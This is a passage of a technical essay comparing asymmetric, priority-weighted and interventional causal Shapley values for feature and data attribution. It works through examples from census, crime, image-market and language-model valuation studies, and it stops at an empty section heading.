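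Frye and colleagues also say that moving features to the front never lowers their values. This is not true in general, as we will see, but we would expect it when causes and effects contain overlapping information, because the feature that enters first gets credit for the overlap.

Van de Wiel and colleagues found a similar shift in data on 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Their random forest predicted how long patients would survive without a relapse, and its C-index on 169 test patients was 0.754. The C-index is roughly the share of pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly, so 0.5 is chance. Retraining the model without any genetic data only lowered the C-index to 0.731. This small drop may understate how much genes matter, because genes may also affect how advanced the tumour is, and the retrained model still had the tumour's stage.

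| Feature | Ordinary share of the C-index | Share with genes before tumour stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, gender and tumour site together | 0.033 | 0.019 |

So the genes' share of the improvement over chance rises from about half to about two thirds. This is useful if one already believes that genes influence tumour stage, but it isn't evidence for that belief, because the arrow from genes to stage is built into the calculation as an assumption. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against interpreting the values causally without further assumptions.

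### Joint effects go to whoever arrives last

Adding causes before their effects shifts credit to the causes when the two carry overlapping information, and to the effects when cause and effect are informative only together.

The simplest case is XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of two binary features, X1 and X2, is 1. Suppose the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing only one of them leaves the expected output at 1/2, so the feature added second gets all the credit. When the output is 1, the credit totals 1/2, and ordinary Shapley values average over both orders, giving each feature 1/4. Heskes and colleagues then add an arrow of zero strength from X1 to X2. The model and the data don't change, but X1 must now come first, so the asymmetric values are 0 for X1 and 1/2 for X2.

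They also looked at stronger links. Let ε measure the dependence, so that the two features match with probability (1 + ε)/2. When both features are 0, the output is 0 and the attributions must sum to −(1 − ε)/2. The conditional rule divides this equally without the order restriction, but with the restriction it gives everything to X2, however small ε is. Heskes and colleagues repeated the calculation for neural networks trained on samples of 100 data points, with 100 runs for each strength, and found the same jump.

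Frye and colleagues ask users to include only causal knowledge that a domain expert has verified, and an arrow of zero strength isn't a causal link. But excluding such arrows doesn't help much, because a real but very weak link has the same effect on the credits and often can't be distinguished from no link in a sample of ordinary size.

A better reply is that the values correctly describe a sequence of events. If X1 happens first, it gives no information about the output, which X2 then determines. This is a sensible way to explain a prediction that develops over time, such as one from an EEG recording. But on this reading the values no longer measure how much each cause matters, because changing either feature alone would flip the output.

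The jump also depends on the interaction between the features. If the coefficient 0.5 in the chain example is replaced by a, so that X2 = a·X1 + U, the distal credit of X1 is 4a, which shrinks smoothly to 0 as the link weakens.

Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) studied such joint effects more generally in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*. Root-cause analysis looks for the original source of a problem, such as a badly configured base station that slows mobile data, so distal orders seem well suited to it. They focused on models that predict a number T. Each feature's ordinary credits then average to zero over the data, so they measured how much of the variance of T each feature explains.

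Write L(X) for the variance of T that the best prediction from X alone explains, and L(X, Y) for the variance that X and Y explain together. The difference

W(X; Y) = L(X, Y) − L(X) − L(Y)

is negative when X and Y mostly repeat each other's information, and positive when they are more informative together than separately. Kelen and colleagues prove that in any given order, a feature's average credit is the variance it explains alone plus its W with the features ahead of it. Later features lose credit when W is negative and gain credit when W is positive.

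Three of their examples show how large the gain can be. In the first two, X1 and X2 are independent standard Gaussian variables. In the third, A and B are independent standard Gaussian variables, X1 = 0.1A + B, X2 = 0.1A − B, and the target is A.

| Target T | Explained by either feature alone | Explained by both | Credit with X1 first (X1, X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2·X1 + 2·X2)² | 32 | 128 | 32, 96 |
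| X1 · X2 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| A | about 0.01 | 1 | about 0.01, 0.99 |

The two features have equal roles in every row, except for the sign of B in the last. The features in the first two rows don't cause each other, but Kelen and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen when one feature causes the other. If X2 = X1 + 2Y, where Y is independent noise, and the target is (X1 + X2)², the root cause X1 again gets a quarter of the credit.

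This also happens in real data. In a dataset on crime in US communities, the share of residents aged 12 to 29 explains 7.58% of the variance in violent crime, and the share of men who have never married explains 9.22%. Together they explain 22.70%, more than the sum of their separate shares, even though they are strongly correlated (0.79). If age enters first, the share of never-married men gets 15.12%, much more than it explains alone. Kelen and colleagues checked all 7,626 pairs of features in this dataset and found positive interactions in a large portion of them.

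To fix this, they use generalised additive models, which predict T with a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. They prove that with these models, two independent features together explain the sum of what each explains alone, so their order no longer matters. For dependent features, W is at most −2 times the covariance between the two features' parts of the model. If those parts tend to rise and fall together, W is negative and the earlier feature benefits, as intended. In the crime example, the two features together now explain 10.83%, and marriage gets 3.25% if it enters second. The example with target A remains a problem, because its best model is already a sum, 5·X1 + 5·X2. Kelen and colleagues consider such cases unnatural and didn't detect any in their data.

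The remedy has a cost, which depends on the data. The table gives the percentage of variance that each kind of model leaves unexplained.

| Data | Unrestricted model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 38.0 | 40.6 |
| Air pollution in five Chinese cities | 62.5 | 83.3 |
| Superconductors | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Mobile network, features in ten groups | 44.2 | 47.2 |

For the mobile network data, domain experts drew a causal graph of the ten groups that allows 1,134 orders. The additive model permitted interactions within groups, and its credits were mostly close to those of the unrestricted model. This result is encouraging for the distal choice when the important interactions stay within groups.

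An additive model, though, leaves out joint effects rather than giving causes their share of them. For the target X1 · X2, the best additive model predicts a constant, and both features get 0. This remedy also requires training a different model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain one already in use. They could instead measure W for the main cause-and-effect pairs and distrust the distal values where W is large and positive. Kelen and colleagues conclude that asymmetric Shapley values generally perform well and remain highly effective when such joint effects are absent.

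### When the outcome causes the features

So far the features have been possible causes of the predicted outcome, but in diagnosis they are often its effects, such as the symptoms of a disease. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Both diabetes and the carbohydrates in the breakfast raise the glucose level. For a given glucose level, a larger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it is another possible explanation for the reading. Ordinary conditional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast negative credit, as if it protected against diabetes.

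The distal choice avoids this. Breakfast affects glucose, so it enters first, and on its own it says nothing about diabetes. It gets 0 and the glucose level gets all the credit. Martin and Haufe compared several earlier causal versions of the Shapley value on this example, and this was the only one that gave credit to glucose and none to breakfast. (They assumed an optimal model, which let them replace its output with the outcome itself.)

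They also found an inconsistency. If X influences M and M influences the outcome, X enters first and gets credit for what it reveals about the outcome. The result changes if both arrows are reversed. Suppose the outcome is an infection, which causes fever, which in turn causes sweating. Fever now enters before sweating, and once we know about the fever, sweating adds no information about the infection. Sweating therefore gets 0, although it would be a useful sign on its own. The ordering rule depends on which features cause each other but not on where the outcome sits in the graph. This matters less if the aim is to explain the model's output, which is always computed from the features.

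### Hidden common causes

Putting causes first doesn't help when two features have no causal order. Heskes and colleagues use the example of obesity and sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops repeatedly during sleep. The two might be correlated because each makes the other worse, or because a genetic factor causes both. In either case, the distal choice weights both orders equally and gives the ordinary conditional values.

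The table applies this to the numbers from the chain example. All four causal structures have the same joint distribution, and the model is again f = 2·X2.

| How X1 and X2 are related | Distal credit (X1, X2) | Expected output after setting X1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | 2, 4 | 2 |
| X2 causes X1 | 0, 6 | 0 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 1, 5 | 0 |
| Each influences the other | 1, 5 | 2 |

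With a hidden common cause, X1 gets a credit of 1 even though changing it would not affect the prediction. Heskes and colleagues attribute this to the conditional value function, which treats every correlation alike. They propose using an interventional value function instead, and argue that there is then "no need to resort to asymmetric Shapley values". The orders and the value function can be chosen separately, so one can also combine an interventional value function with distal orders.

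The two value functions agree more often than this dispute suggests. In an admissible order, each coalition contains all the ancestors of its members. If the graph is complete and there are no hidden common causes, observing the coalition's values gives the absent features the same distribution as setting those values by intervention, because no absent feature is a cause of a present one. Heskes and colleagues prove this equality and show that it also holds for a partial order if the features within each group are correlated only because they influence each other. In these cases, the distal values are the same whether they are computed from observations or interventions.

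Van de Wiel and colleagues defend the conditional version on practical grounds. Computing the effect of an intervention requires knowing whether the correlations within a group come from mutual influence or from a hidden common cause. They say clinical researchers often don't know which, and that the truth may be a mixture of the two. The software of Jullum and colleagues requires users to specify which groups are subject to confounding for the interventional version, but not for the asymmetric conditional one. Not having to specify this is convenient, but the information still matters to anyone who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed.

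Heskes and colleagues accept that distal orders, which put causes first, may be preferable when there is a clear temporal order. They cite theories that people tend to assign credit or blame mainly to the root cause when events follow each other in time. Without such an order, they favour counting all orders, because the results are then much less sensitive to mistakes in the causal model.

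## How the admissible orders are weighted

Frye and colleagues give every admissible order the same weight when computing their distal values. The causal graph doesn't require equal weights, because it determines only which orders are admissible.

In game theory, a random-order value is any average of marginal contributions over randomly drawn orders. The ordinary Shapley value, the precedence value and the asymmetric values are all random-order values that differ only in the probabilities of the orders. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, examined how far each of Shapley's axioms narrows down the possible rules. Lee and colleagues credit him with the result that the rules satisfying efficiency, linearity, the null player property and monotonicity are exactly the random-order values. *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (1999) derives the same family by replacing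 linearity with the requirement that a player's payoff depend only on that player's own marginal contributions.

### Three ways to draw an order

The earlier game with players a, b and c shows how much the probabilities matter. Players b and c earn 1 together, a never adds anything, and an arrow runs from a to b. Three orders are admissible, and there are at least three natural ways to draw one at random:

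- Equal weights: list the admissible orders and give each the same probability.
- Building forwards: choose the first player at random from those without ancestors, then keep choosing at random from the players whose ancestors have all arrived.
- Building backwards: choose the last player at random from those without descendants, then fill the earlier places in the same way from the players who remain.

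| Order | Who completes the pair | Equal weights | Forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | c | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| a, c, b | b | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| c, a, b | b | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Credit to (b, c) | | 2/3, 1/3 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Building an order forwards favours orders whose early choices leave only one way to continue. If c goes first, with probability 1/2, a and b must follow in that order, so c, a, b also has probability 1/2. If a goes first, two orders are still possible, and each has probability 1/4. Building backwards favours a, b, c, because putting c last leaves only one possible order for a and b.

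The gap can be much larger in bigger graphs. Suppose b is in a chain of nine players, the other eight contribute nothing, and c is unconnected to the chain. The table gives c's credit.

| Place of b in the chain | Equal weights | Forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 1/10 | 1/512 | 1/2 |
| At the start | 9/10 | 1/2 | 511/512 |

In this example, building backwards is extremely sensitive to irrelevant descendants but unaffected by irrelevant ancestors. The reverse is true of building forwards, and equal weights are moderately sensitive to both. This is a practical problem because the number of variables along a causal path often depends on what somebody happened to record.

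The three methods agree whenever the features form successive groups, with every feature in one group ahead of every feature in the next. The graph that Frye and colleagues used for the census data had this form, with four features ahead of the other eight. The chain example, in which X1 causes X2, has only one admissible order, so it needs no weighting.

### Weighted Shapley values

Game theorists had studied unequal weights long before this. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On weighted Shapley values*, gave each player a positive weight and sorted the players into ranked classes. As Ertemel (2026) explains in *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences*, the members of a coalition who belong to the highest class present in it split the coalition's dividend in proportion to their weights, and the other members get nothing. If b and c are in the same class with weights 1 and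 2, the unanimity game on {b, c} pays them 1/3 and 2/3.

Drawing the orders backwards gives the same payoffs. One picks the last player from the highest class with probability proportional to weight, then the next-to-last from those left in that class, and so on down through the classes. Players in a higher class therefore arrive later, and within a class a larger weight makes a late arrival more likely. The word "priority" can mislead here because it suggests going first.

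Arriving late raises a feature's share in some games and lowers it in others. In the unanimity game, c's larger weight gives it the larger share. If b and c instead carry the same information, a coalition earns 1 as soon as it includes either of them. The first to arrive gets the 1, so the same weights give 2/3 to b and 1/3 to c. These two games are duals of each other. *On weighted Shapley values* characterises two families of weighted values related by this kind of duality, the first of which suits the division of revenue.

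Weighted Shapley values can represent ranked groups, but not a single arrow from a to b with c unconnected. Ertemel's characterisation shows why. It relies on Luce conditioning, named after a similar rule in the theory of choice. If three players share a unanimity game's payoff as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the first two must keep their 3 to 2 ratio in a unanimity game between just those two, so they get 3/5 and 2/5. The condition applies whenever the smaller group gets a positive share in the larger game.

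The precedence value violates this condition. With equal weights on the three admissible orders, the unanimity game on {a, b, c} gives 0 to a, 2/3 to b and 1/3 to c. Since c gets credit there and a gets none, c should also get everything in the unanimity game on {a, c}. But a arrives after c in the order c, a, b, so a gets 1/3 of that game. In terms of classes, a and c would have to share a class, as would c and b, even though b ranks above a, which is impossible in any ranking.

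Kalai and Samet used a different condition, partnership consistency, to single out their family. A partnership is a group whose members add nothing to outsiders unless all of them take part. The condition requires the members to divide their total payoff as they would if it were the prize in a unanimity game among themselves. Ertemel proves that, given the other axioms, partnership consistency is equivalent to Luce conditioning.

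He also shows that comparisons between pairs are enough to recover the classes and the ratios of weights within each class. One can therefore choose weights by asking somebody how they would divide credit between two players at a time. The answers must be consistent, so if b deserves twice as much as c, and c three times as much as d, then b must deserve six times as much as d.

### Adding weights to a general graph

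The priority-aware Shapley value of Lee and colleagues combines player weights with any directed acyclic graph. Write λᵢ for player i's weight and πₜ for the player in position t of an order. Let Mₜ contain those of the first t players who have no descendants among the first t. The game-theoretic name for them is maximal elements, and they are the players who could have come last so far. Each admissible order then gets a probability proportional to

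Π over positions t of [ λ(πₜ) · |Mₜ| / Σ over k in Mₜ of λₖ ].

Orders that violate an arrow get probability 0. Without the factor |Mₜ|, the number of maximal elements, the formula would be the backward procedure of the weighted Shapley value, and equal weights would give the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the "backwards" column of the first table. The factor cancels the number of choices at each step, so equal weights make all admissible orders equally likely. For successive groups, the product of these factors is the same for every order, so it does not affect their relative probabilities. Both the precedence value and the weighted Shapley value are therefore special cases of the formula.

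Suppose c has weight 2 and the other players each have weight 1. The first position always contributes a factor of 1, because a set with one player has only that player as a maximal element.

| Order | Second position | Third position | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 1/2 |
| a, c, b | 4/3 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 1/3 |
| c, a, b | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1/6 |

Doubling c's weight raises its credit from 1/3 to 1/2 in the game where b and c earn 1 together. More generally, c gets w/(w + 2) if its weight is w. If b and c instead carry the same information, so that whichever arrives first gets the 1, doubling c's weight lowers its credit from 2/3 to 1/2.

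The axioms that Lee and colleagues share with earlier work allow any average over admissible orders. To single out their formula, they add three requirements:

- An order's probability must be proportional to a product with two factors for each position. The state factor depends on the graph and on which players have arrived so far, but not on the weights. The choice factor depends on which of them came last, and the choice factors of all the candidates add up to 1.
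- The choice factors of two candidates must be in the same ratio as their weights.
- If all the weights are equal, all admissible orders must be equally likely.

They prove that only their formula meets all of these requirements. But the first requirement is mostly a convenient mathematical form, and the third assumes equal weighting. The theorem therefore extends equal weighting to unequal players but is not a reason to prefer it.

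Lee and colleagues explain the second requirement as making the probability of choosing each candidate proportional to its weight. This holds for the choice factors but not for the final probabilities. In the example, c has twice the weight of b, yet each comes last half the time. No distribution could make the final probabilities proportional to the weights and also meet the third requirement. If all the weights are equal, proportionality would put c last half the time, but the third requirement makes the orders equally likely, which puts c last a third of the time. In this game, giving c a weight of 2 doubles the odds that c rather than b comes last, from 1:2 to 1:1, so it seems best to read the weights as adjustments to equal weighting.

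### Very large weights

Making a player's weight extremely large moves that player as late in the order as the existing arrows permit. Lee and colleagues prove that, in the limit, this has the same effect as adding arrows in two cases. In the first, the player has no descendants, and the added arrows run to it from all the other players without descendants. In the second, the graph consists of successive groups, and several members of one group share a very large weight. That group then splits in two, with those members in the later part. Weights can never reverse or remove an existing arrow.

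The three-player graph includes both an example and an exception.

| Weight that grows without limit | a, b, c | a, c, b | c, a, b | Equivalent new arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | from b to c |
| b | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | from c to b |
| a | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | none |

In the last row, a comes as late as it can. When c is last, a goes first because it must come before b, and when b is last, a goes second. No set of arrows permits the orders a, b, c and c, a, b while excluding a, c, b. The weight of a has created a rule that depends on which feature comes last, which arrows can't express.

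### Copied training data and census features

Weights are easiest to interpret when the players are pieces of training data. Lee and colleagues simulated a data market with eight providers, who each supplied 100 labelled images. The players were the 800 images, and a coalition's value was the accuracy of a classifier that used only the images in that coalition. The classifier labelled each of 1,000 test images by comparing it with the 20 most similar training images.

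Only one provider, the owner, had original data. A second supplied altered copies of the owner's images, such as rotated or blurred versions. Four others supplied images from generative models, half of them from a model trained on the owner's images and half from one trained on the altered copies. A copier duplicated images from the first two providers, and a poisoner did the same but gave the images wrong labels. The arrows ran from each source to whatever was derived from it.

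Lee and colleagues gave the owner's images and the generated ones a weight of 1. The altered copies had a weight of B, and the copier's and poisoner's images had a weight of B². These are the results for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits:

| Provider | Ordinary Shapley value | Equal admissible orders | Weighted, B = 2 | Weighted, B = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0.096 | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
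| Altered copies | 0.115 | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.055 |
| Generative model: GAN | 0.123 | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.056 |
| Generative model: DDPM | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.062 |
| Generative model: DDIM | 0.108 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| Generative model: flow matching | 0.151 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| Copier | 0.085 | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.006 |
| Poisoner | 0.018 | −0.014 | −0.007 | −0.009 |

The arrows made by far the biggest difference. Without them, the copier's value was almost as high as the owner's, and the altered copies' value was higher. Adding them put the owner's images first in every order and credited them with all the accuracy they could achieve alone, while the copier's value fell to zero. A simpler graph with two groups, the owner followed by everyone else, also gave the owner 0.527, but it gave the copier 0.007 and the altered copies only 0.047, because it omitted other providers'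 reuse of those copies.

The weights had smaller effects, which only partly fit Lee and colleagues' report that increasing B progressively suppresses the credit of the penalised providers. The credit of the altered copies did fall, from 0.093 to 0.055. But the poisoner's value was slightly less negative with the weights than without them, though the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the copier's value rose from −0.0066 to 0.0017 as B went from 2 to 32.

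The likely reason is that a large weight delays a contribution without directly reducing its value, which Lee and colleagues warn about when they introduce the weights. Once almost all the other images are present, a duplicate has little effect on accuracy in either direction. They also found that copied and even mislabelled images helped when only about 100 images had arrived, because the classifier was unstable with about ten examples of each digit. Anyone who wants to punish a provider therefore needs to check what the weight does in that particular game.

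For features, Lee and colleagues reused the census data and trained a network the same size as Frye and colleagues' network. They compared the two-group graph with a more detailed one with 26 arrows, where, for instance, education comes before occupation and marital status comes before a person's role in the household. ChatGPT proposed the arrows, and Lee and colleagues say they aren't making a causal claim. With equal weights, the credits differed noticeably between the two graphs.

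They then varied one feature's weight at a time from 1/256 to 256, keeping the rest at 1, a method they call priority sweeping. Age, sex and race received less credit when they came later in the order, while native country, occupation and role in the household received more. The values of native country and household role changed most, and those of marital status and capital losses were fairly stable.

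The pattern for capital gains was more complicated, with higher values at both extremes than in the middle. Lee and colleagues traced this to two other features by sorting the sampled orders by whether capital gains came before or after each of them.

| Position of capital gains | Share of orders | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| After marital status, before capital losses | 38.7% | 0.0166 |
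| After both | 46.2% | 0.0181 |
| Before both | 11.3% | 0.0184 |
| After capital losses, before marital status | 3.7% | 0.0204 |

Knowing marital status makes capital gains less informative, and knowing capital losses makes them more informative. Capital gains therefore contribute least when they come after marital status but before capital losses. This otherwise common order disappears when the weight is very large, which puts capital gains after both features, or very small, which puts them before both.

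It is hard to say what a weight of 2 on education would mean in a causal explanation, whereas a weight on training data can stand for distrust or legal risk. Varying the weights over a range is still useful for features, because it shows which credits depend heavily on the choice of equal weights. The credit for native country is one of these, and anyone reporting it should probably mention that.

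### Arrows that an order may violate

A graph forces its user to decide whether each arrow is there or not. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, which appeared in May 2026, relax this. Each arrow now has a strength, and an order that violates it becomes less likely instead of impossible. The arrows may also form cycles. If the players have equal weights, an order's probability is proportional to

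exp(−β · V),

where V is the total strength of the arrows that the order violates, and β ≥ 0 determines how heavily violations count.

In the three-player game, suppose the arrow from a to b has strength 1, and write r for exp(−β). The three orders that put a first then have weight 1 relative to b, and the other three have weight r. Player c completes the pair in one order of the first kind and two of the second, so it gets

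(1 + 2r) / (3 + 3r).

With r = 1, violations carry no penalty and c gets the ordinary Shapley value of 1/2. Its credit is 4/9 when r = 1/2 and falls toward the precedence value of 1/3 as r approaches 0.

This could help a user who is unsure about an arrow, but r isn't the probability that the arrow is missing. Someone who thinks the arrow has a 50% chance of being real could average the two extreme answers, which would give c a credit of 5/12. The penalty gives c the same credit when r is 1/3. The strength is also unrelated to the size of a causal effect. A cause that certainly exists but has little influence would still get a strong arrow if the aim is to put causes first.

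Player weights enter position by position, as before. Let Sₜ be the set of the first t players, and let V(k; Sₜ) be the total strength of the arrows from k to other members of Sₜ, all of which the order violates if k comes last among them. The eligibility of k is e(k; Sₜ) = exp(−β · V(k; Sₜ)), and an order's probability is proportional to

Π over t of [ λ(πₜ) · e(πₜ; Sₜ) / Σ over k in Sₜ of λₖ · e(k; Sₜ) ] · [ Σ over k in Sₜ of e(k; Sₜ) ].

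The last sum replaces the count of maximal elements. If the arrows have no cycles, then as β grows, the eligibility of a player with a descendant in Sₜ goes to 0 and that of a maximal element stays at 1, so the formula becomes the earlier one in the limit.

When the graph has cycles, no order respects every arrow, and a very large β selects the orders with the least total violation. Suppose a should precede b, b should precede c, and c should precede a, all with equal strength. The orders (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b) each violate one arrow, and the other three orders violate two. In the limit of large β, only the first three remain, and they are equally likely. No acyclic graph permits exactly those three orders. This extension applies to preferences that people express by voting, but a causal DAG doesn't need it because it has no cycles by definition.

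Lee and colleagues tested the method on 20 language models. A coalition's value was the score out of 10 that an AI judge gave to answers combined from its members' responses to 80 two-part prompts. The arrows came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Each arrow pointed from the preferred model to the less preferred one, and its strength was the preferred model's win rate minus 1/2. The researchers used player weights to add a separate preference for giving credit to open-source models first.

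With neither kind of priority, GPT-4 had the highest value, 1.26. When β was 32 and the player weights were equal, its value rose to 6.85, more than five times the second-highest. GPT-4 won most of its comparisons, so it usually came early in the order, when plenty of credit was available. When Lee and colleagues also set the preference for open-source models to 32, GPT-4 fell to fourth place with 1.05, and the open-source model Guanaco-33B ranked first with 3.98. The two settings multiply quantities in different units, so setting both to 32 doesn't give them equal importance. The team concludes that such a valuation is "not a one-button operation" and recommends publishing results for a range of settings. The same advice applies to features in a causal graph.

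### Counting paths between coalitions

Forré and Jansma also start from a directed acyclic graph, but its points are coalitions. An arrow leads from a coalition to a larger one that it can grow into. The roots, which have no incoming arrows, are the smallest coalitions, and only they receive credit. Each coalition y has a synergy w(y), which corresponds to the dividend in ordinary games. A root r then receives

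Each coalition y contributes w(y) multiplied by the number of paths from r to y and divided by the number of paths from all roots to y, and these contributions are summed over the coalitions.

In the game with the arrow from a to b, the nonempty feasible coalitions are {a}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. The roots are {a} and {c}. Only the full group has any synergy, namely 1, and three paths lead to it:

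- {a} → {a, b} → {a, b, c}
- {a} → {a, c} → {a, b, c}
- {c} → {a, c} → {a, b, c}

Two paths start at {a} and one at {c}, so a gets 2/3 and c gets 1/3. Player b gets nothing because {b} isn't feasible and so isn't a root. The precedence value was 2/3 for b, 1/3 for c and 0 for a.

Each path is one of the admissible orders, and both rules count all three equally, but they assign credit differently. Faigle and Kern's hierarchical strength counts how often a player comes last in a coalition, whereas the path-counting rule here counts how often a player comes first. The two rules agree when there are no arrows between players, because everyone is then equally likely to come first or last. Hierarchical strength also uses orders of all the players, whereas the paths to a coalition involve only its own members, so players who arrive later and contribute nothing can't change the split.

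Three axioms lead to the path formula. The first is linearity. The second, weak elements, requires that removing a non-root coalition with zero synergy leave all credit unchanged. New arrows connect the removed coalition's parents directly to its children, so the number of paths stays the same. The third applies to flat graphs, which contain only roots and coalitions directly above them, and requires each arrow into a coalition to carry an equal share of that coalition's synergy.

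Forré and Jansma support the second axiom with a different three-player game. Each player earns 1 alone. Players a and b can form a pair, which earns 2 and so has no synergy. Player c can join only the full group, which earns 7. The full group's synergy is 4, and one path leads to it from each player, so each player gets 1 + 4/3 = 7/3.

Forré and Jansma compare this with an existing rule that averages contributions along the three chains of growing coalitions. That rule gives 5/3 each to a and b and 11/3 to c, because c joins last in two of the three chains. This happens simply because a and b can form a pair, even though the pair adds nothing. Forré and Jansma argue that players with equal bargaining power should receive equal amounts, which seems right in this game. Their framework can still reproduce the existing rule's result by giving the arrows unequal weights, which assigns 2/3 of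 the full group's synergy to c.

The argument is less persuasive for causes and effects. In the chain example, the feasible coalitions are {X1} and {X1, X2}, so {X1} is the only root and gets the full 6. If X1 is the season and X2 the temperature, the season gets credit even for an unusually warm day that it didn't cause. Forré and Jansma designed their rule for hierarchies whose roots are the basic parts of a system, and they don't propose it for features in a causal graph.

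## Causal Shapley values: features set by intervention

All the rules in the last two sections bring in the graph by changing which orders count. Heskes and colleagues count every order equally and put the graph into the value function instead:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

The value of a feature set S is the model's average output when an intervention sets the features in S to their observed values and every other feature is drawn from its distribution given its causes. A feature's causal Shapley value is its ordinary Shapley value in the game defined by these set values.

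One can estimate v(S) by simulation, going through the features in an admissible order. Each feature in S gets its observed value, whatever values its parents have. Every other feature gets a random draw from its distribution given its parents' values. Each pass produces a complete row of inputs for the model, and the estimate is the model's average output over many such rows.

The causal rule treats absent causes and absent effects differently, which neither of the older rules does. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Suppose education is the only present feature. The marginal rule draws seniority from the whole workforce, as if a degree had no effect on promotion. The conditional rule draws both seniority and age from people with that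 education, as if a degree could change somebody's age. The causal rule draws age from the whole workforce, then draws a seniority that fits the education level.

### The chain in both directions

In the chain example, X1 causes X2, the model is f = 2·X2, and the values must sum to 6. Setting X1 to 2 raises the mean of X2 from 0 to 1, so v({X1}) = 2. Setting X2 to 3 gives an output of 6, whether or not X1 is also set. The causal values are therefore 1 for X1 and 5 for X2, or 2 and 4 if we allow only the order that puts the cause first.

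Now reverse the arrow and keep the joint distribution of the features the same. Setting X1 no longer affects X2, so v({X1}) = 0.

| Rule | Credit (X1, X2) if X1 causes X2 | Credit (X1, X2) if X2 causes X1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Conditional | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Causal | 1, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Causal, causes first | 2, 4 | 0, 6 |

The causal values depend on the direction of the arrow even though both orders of the features have equal weight, so Heskes and colleagues can use the graph and keep the symmetry axiom.

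Frye and colleagues gave up the symmetry axiom because a cause and an effect that determine each other are interchangeable under the conditional value function. They often aren't under the causal one. In the example of the two binary features that always match, the model returns X1 and there is a credit of 1/2 to divide. If X1 causes X2, setting X1 to 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, but setting X2 to 1 leaves it at 1/2, so X1 gets all the credit. If X2 causes X1, setting either feature to 1 raises the expected output to 1, so each gets 1/4. The symmetry axiom holds in both cases.

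The null player axiom also becomes more useful. Parafita and colleagues prove that a feature gets 0 unless it is an ancestor of the output, meaning that the model uses the feature or something the feature influences. The conditional rule doesn't guarantee this, as the matching example showed.

### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues split each contribution into two parts. Suppose the features in S are already present, feature i joins them, and R contains the features that are still absent after that. Then

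direct effect = E[ f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | do(x_S) ] − E[ f(x_S, Xᵢ, X_R) | do(x_S) ],

indirect effect = E[ f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | do(x_S, xᵢ) ] − E[ f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | do(x_S) ].

For the direct effect, we give the model the observed value of feature i but leave the distribution of the absent features unchanged. For the indirect effect, we then update that distribution to reflect the intervention on feature i. The two effects sum to v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) because their shared term cancels. Averaging each effect over the feature orderings therefore splits the Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part.

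The model f = X1 + 2·X2 illustrates both parts. With the original arrow from X1 to X2 and the same observed values, the Shapley values of the two features sum to 8.

| Order | X1: direct, indirect | X2: direct, indirect |
|---|---|---|
| X1, then X2 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| X2, then X1 | 2, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Average | 2, 1 | 5, 0 |

If X1 enters first, it contributes 2 directly and another 2 by raising the expected value of X2 by 1, for a total of 4. If X1 enters second, X2 is already fixed, so X1 contributes only the direct 2. Averaged over the two orders, X1 gets 3 and X2 gets 5.

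The marginal values are 2 and 6. They have no indirect part, because under the marginal rule the distribution of the absent features doesn't depend on the values of the present ones. Conditional values can have an indirect part, which the same formulas give if we replace each intervention with an observation.

"Direct effect" has a slightly unusual meaning here because it is averaged over the orders in which the features can enter. The model multiplies X2 by 2, and X2 is 3 above its average, so its direct effect is 6 when it enters first. When X1 enters first, we already expect X2 to be 1, which reduces the direct effect of X2 to 4 and makes the average 5. The indirect credit for X1 therefore comes out of the direct credit for X2.

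X1 also gets credit for only half of its indirect effect. Setting X1 alone raises the prediction by 2 through X2, but half of the orders set X2 first, so the indirect credit is 1. Parafita and colleagues prove the general rule that a new feature adds nothing once the features already present block every directed path from it to the output. A root cause's credit therefore depends on how many intermediate steps are in the dataset. In a chain of ten features where the model uses only the last, the first feature contributes only if it enters before the other nine, so it gets a tenth of its total effect, whereas it would get all of it if only orders that put causes first were used.

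Heskes and colleagues defend the average over all orders with the theory that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios. Even if that is right, it is hard to see why a scenario's weight should depend on how many measurements somebody happened to record. One clear advantage of the average is that causal values don't jump when an arrow of zero strength is added, because such an arrow doesn't change the effect of any intervention. The cause-first values did jump in the XOR example.

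### Four structures with the same data

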